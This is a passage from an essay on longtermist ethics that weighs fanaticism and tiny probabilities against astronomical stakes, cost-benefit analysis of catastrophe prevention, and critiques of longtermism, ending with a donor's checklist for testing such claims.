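- Each person has a 1/5 chance of being on the small island. If the boat goes there, each therefore has a 3 in 15 chance of survival.
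- Each person has a 4/5 chance of being on the large island. If the boat goes there, each has a 4/5 × 1/3 chance of survival, or 4 in 15.

Heading for the large island gives everyone a better chance, so it seems the better choice. If it doesn't matter morally which people survive, learning who is where should not change the answer.

The same reasoning works for 1,000 people on the small island, 10^24 on the large one and a 10^-20 chance of reaching it. Each person then has about a 10^-21 chance of survival if the boat goes to the small island and about a 10^-20 chance if it heads for the large one, so everyone would have reason to want the captain to gamble. Kowalczyk adds that even a person who ignores tiny probabilities in other decisions would prefer the higher chance of survival.

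This is a strong argument for the gamble when both groups already exist and face death, but it is less clear that it applies to extinction. If humanity dies out, the 10^24 future people never exist, so we can't say that the gamble improves their chances of being rescued. Kowalczyk limits his conclusion to rescues, and suggests that if that conclusion is correct, any remaining objection must be to the kind of good at stake rather than to fanaticism itself.

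### The devil's trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows what we must accept if we reject fanaticism. In its example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with a probability of 0.999, and he keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

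Each trade seems like an improvement, but the last ticket seems much worse than the first. There are three ways to respond:

- **Be fanatical:** the last ticket really is better than the first.
- **Be timid:** at some point, we should refuse to give up a tiny amount of probability, however much larger the reward becomes.
- **Give up transitivity:** each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

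The argument does not depend on these particular numbers. If you are not timid, some larger reward will always make up for a slight drop in probability. You can therefore start with any certain good and repeat such trades until the probability is as close to zero as you like. If your preferences are also transitive, meaning that preferring A to B and B to C commits you to preferring A to C, you must prefer the final gamble to the certain good, which is fanaticism.

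But this doesn't show that we should risk 1,000 lives for a 10^-20 chance of 10^24. If each trade multiplied the number of lives by ten, 51 trades would take us from 1,000 lives to 10^54, the largest total in Newberry's table, with a 95% chance of success. Lowering the probability to 10^-20 takes about 46,000 trades. If those trades end at 10^24 lives, each one adds only 0.105% more lives and lowers the probability by 0.1%, which is much less tempting than the devil's offer. A general theory of choice still has to address the paradox, because it should cover imaginary cases too, but someone can refuse our gamble without refusing any trade as good as the devil's.

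### What each answer costs

Timidity can require strange choices even when the probabilities are ordinary. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid person might prefer it to a 9.9% chance of saving any larger number. Suppose a winning ticket instead saves 10,000 lives, except in the 1% of wins where the machinery fails, when it saves 999. This is clearly an improvement. We can repeat the change, each time multiplying the usual number of lives by ten and subtracting one from the number saved when the machinery fails. After a thousand changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. The timid person still prefers the original raffle, although every change was an improvement.

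Timidity also makes our choices depend on places we can't affect. A timid person may refuse to accept a slightly lower chance of creating some lives in return for a much larger number. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that, in such a case, most of the original chance concerns lives in a distant galaxy that we can't affect. We then choose between a minute chance of creating a few lives here and a chance a trillion times as large of creating a trillion times as many. The second option is obviously better, but it is the one the timid person refused.

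Fanaticism also has problems, as a lottery called the St Petersburg gamble shows. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the lottery creates two happy lives if that happens on the first toss, four on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value (1/2 × 2, then 1/4 × 4), so the expected value is infinite. The lottery is therefore worth more than any result it can produce, and whatever number of lives you won, you would want to exchange it for another play. Beckstead and Thomas show that even without the expected value rule, fanaticism leads to lotteries that are worth more than any of their results.

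Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, uses such lotteries to argue against the principle that distant events we can't affect should not change our choices. The example adds a coin toss to the St Petersburg gamble. On heads, lottery X creates one life and lottery Y creates one less than twice the number from the original gamble. On tails, X and Y swap results. On its own, X has a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven, and so on. Each result is one life fewer than the original gamble gives at the same probability, so X is worse than the original gamble. Y is also worse, because it has the same odds as X.

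If distant events should make no difference, playing the original gamble both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than playing X here and Y there. But X and Y together always create twice as many lives as the original gamble, and so do two copies of the original gamble that use the same coin tosses, so neither pair can be better than the other. The principle that made timidity look absurd therefore fails in its general form, at least if only the number of happy lives matters. A version limited to lotteries with finitely many outcomes would still count against timidity, but Russell sees no obvious reason to accept only that version.

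A person who gives up transitivity can accept each of the devil's trades and still prefer the first ticket to the last. Huemer's objection applies to them too, since they could pay for every exchange and end up where they started. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they think the problems with the other two positions make it reasonable to take this one more seriously.

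### A limit on value

One way to be timid is to limit how much any number of lives can count in decisions under risk. We can do this even if we think each life matters equally, by calculating with a bounded "utility" instead of the value itself. Suppose the utility of saving *N* lives is *N*/(*N* + *K*), which approaches 1 as *N* grows, and *K* is a trillion. Saving 1,000 people then has a utility of about 10^-9. Saving 10^24 people has a utility of almost 1, so a 10^-20 chance of saving them has an expected utility of only about 10^-20, and we should save the 1,000.

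However, the answer depends on *K*, and we can decide that there is a limit without knowing where to put it. If *K* is above about 1.1 × 10^23, the same formula favours the gamble.

A limit can also reverse our choices when we multiply all the rewards by the same amount. With *K* at a trillion, a 10% chance of saving 100,000 people is still better than saving 1,000 for certain. If both groups are a trillion times larger, saving the smaller group for certain becomes about ten times as good as the gamble. Wilkinson counts this kind of inconsistency among the costs of rejecting fanaticism.

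If total value has a limit, how much a rescue counts may depend on how many good lives exist elsewhere, as it does on moral views that give each extra life less value. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose records show an equally happy past, though there is a very small chance that historians falsified them. Its citizens might prefer an action that helps a few people only if the records are false to one that helps everyone if they are true, because such a happy past would already put the total near its limit. Adopting a limit to avoid long shots may therefore lead someone to choose a different kind of long shot.

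Even a person who thinks utility probably has a limit may not escape fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas consider people who treat uncertainty between moral theories like any other uncertainty, by taking a weighted sum of the theories' utilities. If one theory's utilities have no limit, the sum has no limit either, however small that theory's weight. They regard this partly as a reason to doubt that we should combine moral theories this way.

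### Ignoring the smallest probabilities

A simpler rule is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. In a 1714 letter, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring cases with a very small probability. Bradley Monton, a modern defender of the idea, calls it Nicolausian discounting. With a threshold of one in a trillion, we would refuse both our gamble and Pascal's mugger.

The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the outcomes. If the devil offers a 50% chance of ten happy years, those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. Ignoring them all would make the offer worthless. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, in which we set aside an outcome only if the total chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the threshold. We then use these extreme outcomes only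 to break ties.

This version still treats probabilities just above and below the threshold very differently. Creating one life with a probability slightly above the threshold is at least as good as creating 10^80 lives with a probability slightly below it, even if the two probabilities differ by only a few trillionths of a percent. This version also still favors many long shots. With a threshold of 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough reward is still better than any given certain good.

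Another difficulty arises when many people each have a very small effect on the same outcome. Suppose ten million people each consider giving $100 to a programme that needs $1 billion. If each donor ignores their own tiny effect on the risk of extinction, the programme gets nothing, but a government considering the whole $1 billion might find the effect large enough to count. It seems wrong for the programme's value to depend on whether one payer or ten million decide. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, discounting small probabilities protects us from Pascal's mugging, but Kosonen argues that it does not defeat the case for longtermism.

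### Uncertainty about everything else

Tarsney's *Expected Value, to a Point* (2025) proposes a less arbitrary way to draw the line. It relies on a rule called stochastic dominance, under which an option is better if it is at least as likely as the alternative to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some level. By itself, this rule doesn't decide between our two options, because the safe one is more likely to save at least one person and the gamble is more likely to save over 1,000.

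The rule can decide between the two options once we include our uncertainty about how much good exists elsewhere. Suppose, for simplicity, that the number of good lives in the rest of the universe is equally likely to be anything within a very wide range. Saving 1,000 people raises the overall total past a given number near the middle of that range only if the rest of the universe falls short of that number by 1,000 or less. The gamble does so only if it succeeds and the shortfall is no more than 10^24.

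If the range is 10^30 lives wide, the safe option has a 10^-27 chance of making the difference and the gamble has a 10^-26 chance. The gamble is ten times as likely to take us past the total, which matches the ratio of the expected values. If the range is only 10^20 lives wide, the safe option has a 10^-17 chance and the gamble at most a 10^-20 chance. (The comparison goes wrong at the ends of the range, so the full result requires probabilities that tail off gradually instead of stopping.)

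With enough background uncertainty, stochastic dominance requires us to follow expected value in ordinary decisions, and possibly in our example too. For gambles with much smaller probabilities, we may choose either option. Russell, discussing a 2020 version of the theory, calls this rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted", because the extreme gamble is neither better nor worse than the safe option. The theory also leaves many other pairs of options unranked. Whether we must gamble also depends on how uncertain we are about life in other galaxies, and people find this kind of dependence strange in timid theories.

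Wilkinson uses similar mathematics to argue for fanaticism. If fanaticism is false, some risky option is no better than a safe one. But if we are uncertain in the right way about how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley, the risky option dominates the safe one and so is better. Archaeologists could remove that uncertainty, and we know in advance that, whatever they found, we would then judge the risky option no better than the safe one. Wilkinson thinks it is absurd to prefer an option when we know that learning more would remove the preference.

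Russell replies that fanatics have the same problem. They must accept that some lotteries are better than every result those lotteries could produce. Given two separate lotteries of this kind, one slightly better than the other, fanatics prefer the better one. But once they learn its result, whatever it is, they will wish they had the other. So the principle Wilkinson uses to defend fanaticism rules it out.

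Russell finds every consistent combination of principles strange. If we keep the principle about learning more, we must reject fanaticism and accept either that distant lives affect our choices even when we know exactly how many there are, or that a galaxy can run out of room for further value. If we give up the principle, more information can make our decisions worse. He thinks it is too early to be confident in any option.

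### Discounting weak estimates

The proposals so far take the 10^-20 as given. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned such estimates in a 2011 post, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He argued that an extraordinary result from a rough calculation is often more likely to be a mistake than an extraordinary opportunity. He therefore proposed combining the estimate with a prior (what we would expect of such projects before seeing the calculation) and giving less weight to whichever is less precise.

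Suppose the good that projects do follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 unit. We calculate that a new project will do *X* units of good, with a standard error as large as *X* itself. Combining this result with the bell curve gives an estimate of *X*/(*X*² + 1), which is 0.5 when *X* is 1, about 0.1 when *X* is 10, and about 0.001 when *X* is 1,000. If the error grows in proportion to the result, then raising *X* further above 1 should lower our estimate of the good the project will do.

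This explains some of our reluctance to gamble without assuming that value has a limit. Kowalczyk gives a similar explanation, imagining a reliable expert who says that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the true probability could be higher or lower by just 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved is anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so we can't be sure that the donation is better than saving one life. In our own example, an error of 10^-20 in either direction would put the expected number of lives anywhere from zero to 20,000. Uncertainty alone doesn't lower the average of these possibilities, but Karnofsky's argument does, because it gives us a reason to think that extraordinary estimates are usually too high.

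The size of the discount depends heavily on the prior. On the bell curve above, fewer than 1 in 10^23 projects would be at least ten standard deviations better than average. Someone who thinks a few actions in history have had enormous effects would choose a prior that makes such effects more probable, and would discount less. The discount also doesn't solve the original paradox, because if we knew the chance was exactly 10^-20, as we might in a fair lottery, there would be no weak estimate to correct.

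### If the future could be infinite

We can't use expected value to choose between actions if every action leaves some chance of an infinite number of good lives. Even a 10^-20 chance of infinitely many good lives has infinite expected value, so every action has the same expected value.

If a higher chance of an infinite good is always better, then any increase in that chance, however small, outweighs every finite benefit. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible, and who must choose between building a utopia and looking for a way to achieve infinite value. They would probably keep spending nearly everything on the search, even as they became more and more certain that it was hopeless.

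Fanaticism leads to this position because, if some finite reward is large enough to justify a gamble, an infinite reward at the same probability must justify it too. Putting an upper limit on value or ignoring small enough probabilities avoids the problem.

Preventing extinction might be a good idea whether we are pursuing an infinite good or a finite one, because people have to survive to achieve either. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that pursuing infinite value would give us very odd reasons for what we do. The main reason not to smoke would be that we might live long enough for someone to discover how to give us infinite value, and the suffering that lung cancer causes would hardly matter.

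### How small the probabilities really are

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a post about Pascal's mugging, criticizes the way people now use the name for any argument that combines a low probability with very high stakes. Ord's 2020 estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years may be wrong, but nobody would ignore a risk that large as too improbable. The probabilities become small when we ask how much a particular action reduces the risk.

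The table scales Tarsney's lowest and highest estimates for spending $1 million, assuming the effect is proportional to the amount spent.

| Spending | Lowest estimate of the increase in the chance of survival | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 × 10^-18 | 10^-11 |
| $1 million | 2 × 10^-14 | 10^-7 |
| $1 billion | 2 × 10^-11 | 10^-4 |

On the highest estimate, spending $1 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction, and governments regularly pay to reduce risks of that size. Spending $1 million has a 1 in 10 million chance, which is roughly the risk of dying on a ten-mile drive in the United States, and people wear seat belts for such drives. On the lowest estimate, a $100 donation has a chance easily small enough for the paradoxes to matter.

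Russell calculates from Bostrom's 2003 paper that lowering existential risk by one part in 10^24 would be better than saving 100,000 people directly. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who asks for a pint in a pub. He needs no magic powers because he relies only on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic credences about how everyday actions might affect it.

A project can also be much more likely to prevent extinction than humanity is to reach the future that makes the project look so valuable. In Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, one way to get 10^24 expected lives is to assign a one in a trillion probability to humanity settling the Milky Way. A project that lowers the risk of extinction by 10^-8 then has only a 10^-20 chance of saving such a future, the same as in our example. If the 10^24 expected lives instead come from a one in a thousand probability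 of settling the Solar System, the chance is 10^-11. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a trillion would count the Solar System case but not the Milky Way case. They would also count the cautious estimate of 10^14 lives on Earth, which requires no space settlement.

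## Choosing without leaning on the largest numbers

Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and lowers the risk that humanity dies out in the next few years by one in a million. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125,000 each. A government would normally consider that a bargain, since American agencies value a saved life at millions of dollars. But donors can save more lives with the same money by buying bednets. GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bednets could save a life, as Thorstad notes, and at that price $1 billion would save 200,000 people.

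Now suppose that 10^14 people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that escaping this one danger ensures its survival. The programme then saves 100 million lives at $10 each, which makes it 500 times as cost-effective as bednets.

Counting future generations can therefore reverse the choice, even without an astronomical number of them. The two options break even when 2 × 10^11 lives are at stake, which is twenty centuries at 10^10 lives per century. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% in every century, surviving this one is worth only 5 × 10^10 lives, so the programme costs $20,000 per life and bednets are again the better choice. If the risk stays at 1%, the programme costs $1,000 per life and is better than bednets.

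The largest figures matter when the programme reduces the risk by much less. Tarsney's lowest and highest estimates, scaled to $1 billion of spending, are reductions of 1 in 50 billion and 1 in 10,000. The table gives the cost per life saved for these estimates and for the imagined programme, again assuming that survival now secures the future lives.

| Reduction in extinction risk | Counting people alive today | Counting 10^14 lives | Counting 10^24 lives |
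|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,250 | 10 cents | under a cent |
| 1 in a million | $125,000 | $10 | under a cent |
| 1 in 50 billion | $6.25 billion | $500,000 | under a cent |

If $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000, the programme beats bednets even counting only people alive today. If it lowers the risk by 1 in 50 billion, the programme beats bednets only if more than 10^16 lives are at stake, which would require humanity to settle space or last about 100 million years on Earth. People who disagree about such a programme may learn more by comparing their estimates of how much the money lowers the risk than by arguing about how many people could live in the galaxy.

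### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments mostly ask whether their own citizens get more from a programme than they pay for it. The imagined programme would save 330 Americans out of 330 million, at about $3 million each. In a country of 5 million people, it would save five, at $200 million each, so a small country has good reason to let others pay.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this kind of test to real proposals. They argue that it justifies far more spending than governments now provide, even if future generations do not matter at all.

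American agencies put a price on saving a life by estimating what people will pay to lower their own risk of death. They base these estimates mostly on the extra wages that dangerous jobs offer. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their risk by one in 10,000, they would together pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

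Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they put the risk of one from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI disasters at 17% or more over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

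Their proposals include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit in four steps:

1. If a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion out of fewer than 9 billion people, each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it.
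2. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit might come only at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of this benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the cost of the proposals. With the figures Shulman and Thornley find more realistic (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

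The weakest input is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours, and claim that the proposals would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They admit that a full defence would take more detail than they can give. On their cautious assumptions, the proposals pay for themselves only if they reduce the risk by at least about 0.06 points. A reduction of that size is only about 3% of the decade's risk on Ord's estimates, but it would be about a third if the true risk were ten times lower.

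They also call the estimates for AI the most speculative, and note that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do. But about $300 billion of the $320 billion in costs they itemise is for preventing pandemics, and they have a separate argument for that part, which doesn't require estimating the probability of an unprecedented disaster. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year. Reducing this risk by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost each year.

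The proposals pass a government's test but may not be the best use of a donation. They would save about 5 million lives worldwide at $80,000 each, 16 times the price of saving a life with bednets.

Discounting also keeps the far future from affecting the result. At 7% a year, one life saved today counts as much as about 650 million lives saved 300 years from now. Ord accepts discounting money, because people can invest it and later generations will probably be richer. But he rejects discounting well-being merely because it comes later, and cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when *others* receive a benefit.

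### Why leave future generations out

Shulman and Thornley could have strengthened their case by counting future people, but they think the longtermist argument would then justify too much. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in extinction risk. It might cut pensions and medical care, or pay people to live in sealed underground colonies. They argue that voters would not keep such a government in office, although Coleman and colleagues found that people's support for preventing extinction depends on whether they also have other issues in mind.

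Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. The best measures already pass a cost-benefit test, and each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance lowers the risk by half a percentage point. Halving the other as well lowers it by only another quarter of a point.

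The main exception is a refuge, a shelter whose occupants could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. It would save few people alive today, so their safety alone would not justify its cost. Shulman and Thornley would also count what citizens are willing to pay because of their moral commitments. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to persuade people to pay more, but also to commit to not pushing governments beyond what citizens will accept.

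### Survival compared with progress

Even someone who cares most about the far future might prefer to improve it in some way other than preventing extinction. Ord's framework treats the value of the future as the area under a curve of value over time, which lets us compare the alternatives. The table shows how much value each type of change adds.

| Change | What it does to the curve | Value it adds |
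|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Moves it earlier | Years gained × (final value per year − present value per year) |
| Speed-up | Makes all later progress faster | Total time saved × (final value per year − average value per year) |
| Gain | Raises it by a fixed amount | That amount × humanity's duration |
| Enhancement | Raises it by a fixed percentage | That percentage of the whole future |
| Lower near-term extinction risk | Makes the future more likely to happen | The percentage rise in the chance of survival × the whole future |

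Some of these comparisons don't require estimating how large the future is. An increase in the chance of survival from 80% to 81% is a relative increase of 1.25%, so it adds as much value as making every future year 1.25% better, whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a trillion.

An advancement usually does worse than reducing extinction risk, as in Bostrom's comparison of safety with speed. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, and value per year eventually levels off far above today's, reaching every stage of progress a year earlier is worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord thinks advancing everything by a year might take about a year's work by everyone alive. The imagined programme would do about as much good for $1 billion, or 0.001% of the world's annual income.

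This assumes that humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance because the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If humanity's own technology will destroy it, faster progress may also bring that date forward. In that case, the advancement only removes one year of value at today's level, which makes the future worse.

Ord also asks whether a change would have happened anyway. A scientist who makes a discovery ten years before someone else would have made it gives people ten years of benefit rather than a permanent one. Many apparent speed-ups and enhancements are temporary for this reason. The effects of extinction are clearly permanent, since nobody can correct it later.

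The framework requires that we can assign value to particular times and add it up, so it can't represent the view that a life adds less value because many people have already lived. It also leaves out moral rules and personal freedoms that matter for reasons other than the value they produce. Real progress is uneven, and Ord thinks advancing defensive technology or collective wisdom could lower existential risk, in which case it may be worth much more than a pure advancement.

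### A safer future or a better one

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the future humanity would have if it survives may be about as high a priority as ensuring its survival. He gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but would then get a future only 10% as good as the best it could feasibly achieve. Both figures are close to his own views.

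Removing the whole risk of catastrophe would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10% of the best one, a gain of 2% of the best future's value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 90 percentage points of value with a probability of 80%, a gain of 72%. The second gain is 36 times as large. Raising the value of the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would achieve as much as removing all the risk.

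The ratio depends heavily on the two inputs. If the chance of survival is *S* and the surviving future has a fraction *F* of the best feasible value, the ratio is

*S*(1 − *F*) / ((1 − *S*)*F*)

MacAskill's table gives a ratio of 361 for a 95% chance of survival and a future worth 5% of the best, and 9,801 for 99% and 1%. But the ratio is 1 when both inputs are 80%, and preventing catastrophe is the larger problem when the chance of survival is 80% and the future is worth 90% of the best.

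The case therefore depends on whether a fairly good future would fall far short of the best one. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that it would, because the best futures are a narrow target that people are unlikely to aim for. One of their essays in *Better Futures* (2025) treats value as a product of several factors. With four factors, each at half its maximum, a future would have a sixteenth of the best possible value.

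Such a fraction is hard to judge because the best feasible future may be astronomically large. If it contains 10^24 excellent lives, then on the total view a future in which 10^14 people live equally well on Earth is worth only a ten-billionth as much. Yet that same future could be close to the best one possible without space settlement. Someone who finds 10% plausible should check whether they are thinking about how good people's lives would be or how many galaxies people would settle.

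The ratio of 36 also compares the value of completely solving each of two problems, which nobody can do. With MacAskill's figures, a one in a million reduction in extinction risk raises the expected value of the future by 1.25 parts in a million. To match that, another $1 billion project would have to permanently improve the future, if humanity survives, by the same proportion. MacAskill suggests working to prevent a few people from taking control of the world, give advanced AI good values, and settle how people will govern space and treat digital minds. He thinks the strongest objection to his view is doubt about whether such work can succeed.

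*Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) gives reasons for those doubts. People have been trying to change values and institutions for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions, and there is no clear mechanism that would make an improvement last as long as extinction would. A mechanism may exist if some set of values or form of government eventually becomes permanent, but estimates of how likely that is, and how much anyone can influence it, are largely subjective.

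MacAskill wants society to reach a state he calls "viatopia", in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions carefully while keeping other futures open. He does not describe the ideal future in detail. Viatopia includes survival, so working toward it conflicts with efforts to prevent extinction mainly when the two compete for money and attention.

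### How far the argument reaches

Greaves and Tarsney think the standard argument for longtermism establishes less than many of its supporters believe. Even if all its premises are true, it directly supports only what they call minimal longtermism, the view that philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers should put much more effort into reducing existential risks from technology. This effort might take less than 2% of the world's income.

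Expansive longtermism makes the stronger claims that there are many ways to greatly improve the far future, that effects on the far future determine which option is best in nearly every decision, and that this would remain true even if people spent over half of the world's income on influencing the far future.

A transport minister planning bus routes can't spend the money on preventing pandemics instead, and someone choosing breakfast doesn't have a nuclear arms treaty as an option. An expansive longtermist might reply that a nutritious breakfast makes a person slightly more productive, which slightly raises economic growth and so has some effect on humanity's prospects. If 10^30 lives are at stake, even that effect may matter more than how the breakfast tastes. Greaves and Tarsney find this argument suggestive but inconclusive. If work on existential risk is only ten or a hundred times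 as valuable as the best ways of helping people now, breakfast's effects on the far future may be too weak to matter.

The size of the future also affects how much to spend on reducing existential risk. Greaves and Tarsney consider a simple model in which the world can spend money on reducing that risk or on present consumption, and each doubling of spending on either adds the same amount of value. The benefit of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to the amount already spent. They assume that the world spends $1 billion a year on existential risk, or 0.001% of its income.

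If an extra dollar spent now on reducing existential risk does 10 times as much good as giving it to someone in extreme poverty, the world should spend about 0.25% of its income on reducing that risk. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the world should spend about 71%, leaving everyone about $3,570 a year to live on. Greaves and Tarsney think there are reasonable grounds for either ratio. The imagined $1 billion programme is 500 times as cost-effective as bednets when 10^14 lives are at stake. Using 500 as the ratio in the model gives about 11% of world income.

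The model also casts doubt on Shulman and Thornley's claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy. Raising spending from 0.001% to 0.25% of world income multiplies it by 250, and raising it from 0.25% to 71% multiplies it by about 284, so in the model both increases add about the same value. For Shulman and Thornley's claim to hold, returns must fall faster than this. Their point about overlapping measures gives some reason to expect that, but Greaves and Tarsney consider the case for their own model far from conclusive, so the question is open.

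Even if spending 71% would have the best results, it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to spend that much. Greaves and Tarsney compare this with global poverty. Most people who deny that they must give away 99% of their income still think poverty gives them a reason to donate something.

### When present suffering looks small

Greaves and Tarsney describe a world in which most people work on preventing extinction, live on rice and beans, and have little healthcare or entertainment. They think burnout and conflict would probably make this world unstable. Critics also worry that even without such a reorganisation of society, thinking about the far future may make people care less about the present.

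In a 2021 article for Project Syndicate, the philosopher Peter Singer warned that concern about existential risk can shrink today's problems "to almost nothing" and seem to justify almost anything that makes survival more likely. He credited the philosopher Émile Torres, who then published as Phil Torres. Singer pointed out that Marx never expected a government to terrorise its people in his name, yet Lenin and Stalin used his vision of the future to justify their crimes. He did not accuse today's longtermists of supporting atrocities.

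In *Against longtermism*, an essay that The Living Library reproduces in part, Torres quotes Bostrom describing the two world wars, AIDS and the Chernobyl accident as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres also quotes him calling a collapse of civilisation from which humanity recovers "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

Defenders reply that these quotations are selective or out of date. Right after the line about a small misstep, Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should simply view both a collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad. A forum post, *Response to Torres’ The Case Against Longtermism*, accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argues that newer versions of longtermism, especially Ord's, avoid them. Another, *Remarks about longtermism inspired by Torres’s Against*, says that Torres confuses longtermism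 with one kind of technological utopianism that some early supporters held.

These replies show that a longtermist need not belittle present suffering. But the warning is partly about psychology, and the experiments on numbing give it some support. Someone who often compares disasters with the loss of 10^24 lives might come to feel that the disasters are trivial, even if in their theory every death matters equally.

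The concern about justifying harm is partly about the theory itself. Suppose a policy would certainly kill a million people and lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. With 10^14 future lives at stake, it would save 100 million people in expectation, so someone who ranks options only by expected value should approve of it. MacAskill avoids this conclusion by denying that people should always maximise the good by any means, but that answer relies on a moral rule from outside the calculation. The policy also calls for caution in practice because the million deaths are certain, while the one-in-a-million estimate could easily be wrong.

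Singer recommends reducing extinction risk in ways that also help people now and in the near future. Pandemic prevention fits this advice well, but a refuge that protects a few hundred people does not. He also claims that reducing poverty and improving education are as likely to help at a critical moment in history as almost anything else. Greaves and Tarsney agree that better education could make voters and officials better at managing risks. But governments and charities already spend a great deal on education, so an extra dollar may do little to improve humanity's chances of survival. Singer's claim needs its own estimate, just as a claim about pandemic research does.

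### Checking an argument about astronomical stakes

A donor who reads that a project is overwhelmingly important because of its effects on the future can test the claim with a few calculations. A donor with $1 billion, for example, might be considering bednets, the imagined programme, and a refuge that would raise humanity's chance of recovering from an otherwise final disaster by one in a million.

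1. **Vary the inputs.** With 10^14 future lives at stake, the programme saves 100 million people, compared with 200,000 for bednets. If its effect on extinction risk is a thousand times smaller, it saves only 100,000, and bednets win. The result is the same if the number of future lives is a thousand times smaller. The donor should therefore find out how confident anyone can be that either figure is correct to within a factor of 500.
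2. **Compare the options side by side.** Each option should have the same budget and the same unit. The table does this for expected lives saved, although it leaves out the long-run effects of bednets, which nobody knows how to estimate.
3. **Drop the largest scenario.** This does not mean assuming that the scenario is false. It shows whether the choice depends on it.
4. **See what survives.** The donor can also drop future people altogether, as some person-affecting views would, and check whether any reason to fund the project remains.

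| Lives that count | Bednets | Programme | Refuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 future lives | 200,000 | 10^18 | 10^18 |
| 10^14 future lives | 200,000 | 100 million | 100 million |
| All centuries, with a 20% extinction risk in each | 200,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Only people alive today | 200,000 | 8,000 | almost none |

Dropping the 10^24 figure doesn't change the ranking, so a donor shouldn't reject the programme just because galaxies full of people sound absurd. Replacing 10^14 lives with a constant 20% risk does change it, so the danger in later centuries is a better subject for further research than space travel.

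The programme and the refuge look almost identical when we count future generations. If we count only people alive today, the programme still saves 8,000, enough to pass an ordinary government test. The refuge saves almost none, so the case for it depends entirely on future generations.
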